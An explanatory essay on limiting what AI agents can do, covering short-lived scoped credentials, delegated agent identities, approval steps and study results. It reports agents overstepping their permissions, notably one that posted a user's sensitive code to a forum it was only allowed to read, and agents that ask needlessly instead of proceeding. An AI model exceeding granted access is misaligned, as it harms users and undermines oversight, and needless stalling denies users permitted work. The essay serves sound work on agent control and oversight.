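People use agents because they don't want to specify every step. An agent investigating why a website is slow may need the logs, the database, the network settings and the code, and nobody can tell beforehand where the cause is. If it has access to only one, it may fail at a job that a more trusted agent would finish in minutes.

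Larry Maccherone, the founder of the software company Lumenize, makes a stronger version of this complaint to ReversingLabs. He argues that software can repair its own security flaws only if its AI has enough freedom to act, so restricting the AI makes the system less capable and less secure. An agent also behaves in new ways each time it runs, and nobody can approve the new behaviour in advance. He would rather invest in detecting failures quickly and learning from them.

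Dave Hayes, of the login software company FusionAuth, replies in the same article that permissions can be predictable even when a model isn't. The credential should give access only to what the agent strictly needs, expire quickly and be easy to revoke. This answers Maccherone's point about new behaviour, because the database server checks only whether an account may change a record, and nobody has to predict what the agent will try.

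Short-lived credentials also address much of the complaint about usefulness, because an agent can have broad access over a week without having it all at once. Suppose an agent works with 20 systems. With a permanent credential for each, it could damage any of them at any hour, so the exposure is 480 system-hours a day. If it does the same work as 20 half-hour tasks a day, each with a credential that covers one system and expires when the task ends, the exposure is 10 system-hours. A token left in a file would also have expired long before another agent came across it.

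A person, or a fixed policy outside the agent's control, has to decide which credential each task gets. If the agent can obtain any credential by describing its task the right way, the limit again depends on the agent's own judgement, like a rule in the prompt. When a user connects an agent to Railway's newer interface for AI tools, for example, she chooses in her browser which workspaces and projects the agent may enter, and it receives a short-lived token. The agent can still misuse a permitted tool within a permitted project, so Abdelwahab goes too far in claiming that the interface's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue.

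Giving the agent its own identity also helps. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a proposal for authorizing agents, argues that agents should act on permissions their users delegate to them rather than impersonate those users. A database can then give the agent fewer rights than the programmer it works for, and the database's records show which of the two deleted something.

Maccherone is more convincing when he warns against adding one approval step after another, because people stop reading requests that appear all day. Quick detection isn't enough for an action that nobody can reverse, but a company can make more actions reversible, as Railway did, and then give agents more freedom to take them. It can reserve approvals for the few actions that remain irreversible, such as payments to new recipients.

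Some of those decisions can't be reduced to permissions. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, a user let an agent read a programming forum but not post there, and the agent published sensitive code in a reply under her account. Read-only access would have prevented that. But if she had wanted it to post questions for her, the forum could not have distinguished a harmless question from one that revealed her employer's code. Agents meant to send emails or issue refunds pose the same problem.

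For such actions, the agent or the system has to ask a person. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, agents that consulted the user before finishing a task overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for the model, the harness and the kind of task, though agents may ask in situations they would have handled well anyway. *DelegationBench* (2026) adds that the experiment measured only overreach, so an agent could get a perfect score by asking about everything, which would make it very tiresome to use.

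*Babysitting AI Agents* counted 276 reports of agents that took a serious step without asking and 81 of agents that asked when they should have carried on. This suggests that users suffer from the first fault more often, though the real gap may be smaller, because people are probably more likely to report a lost file than an unnecessary question.
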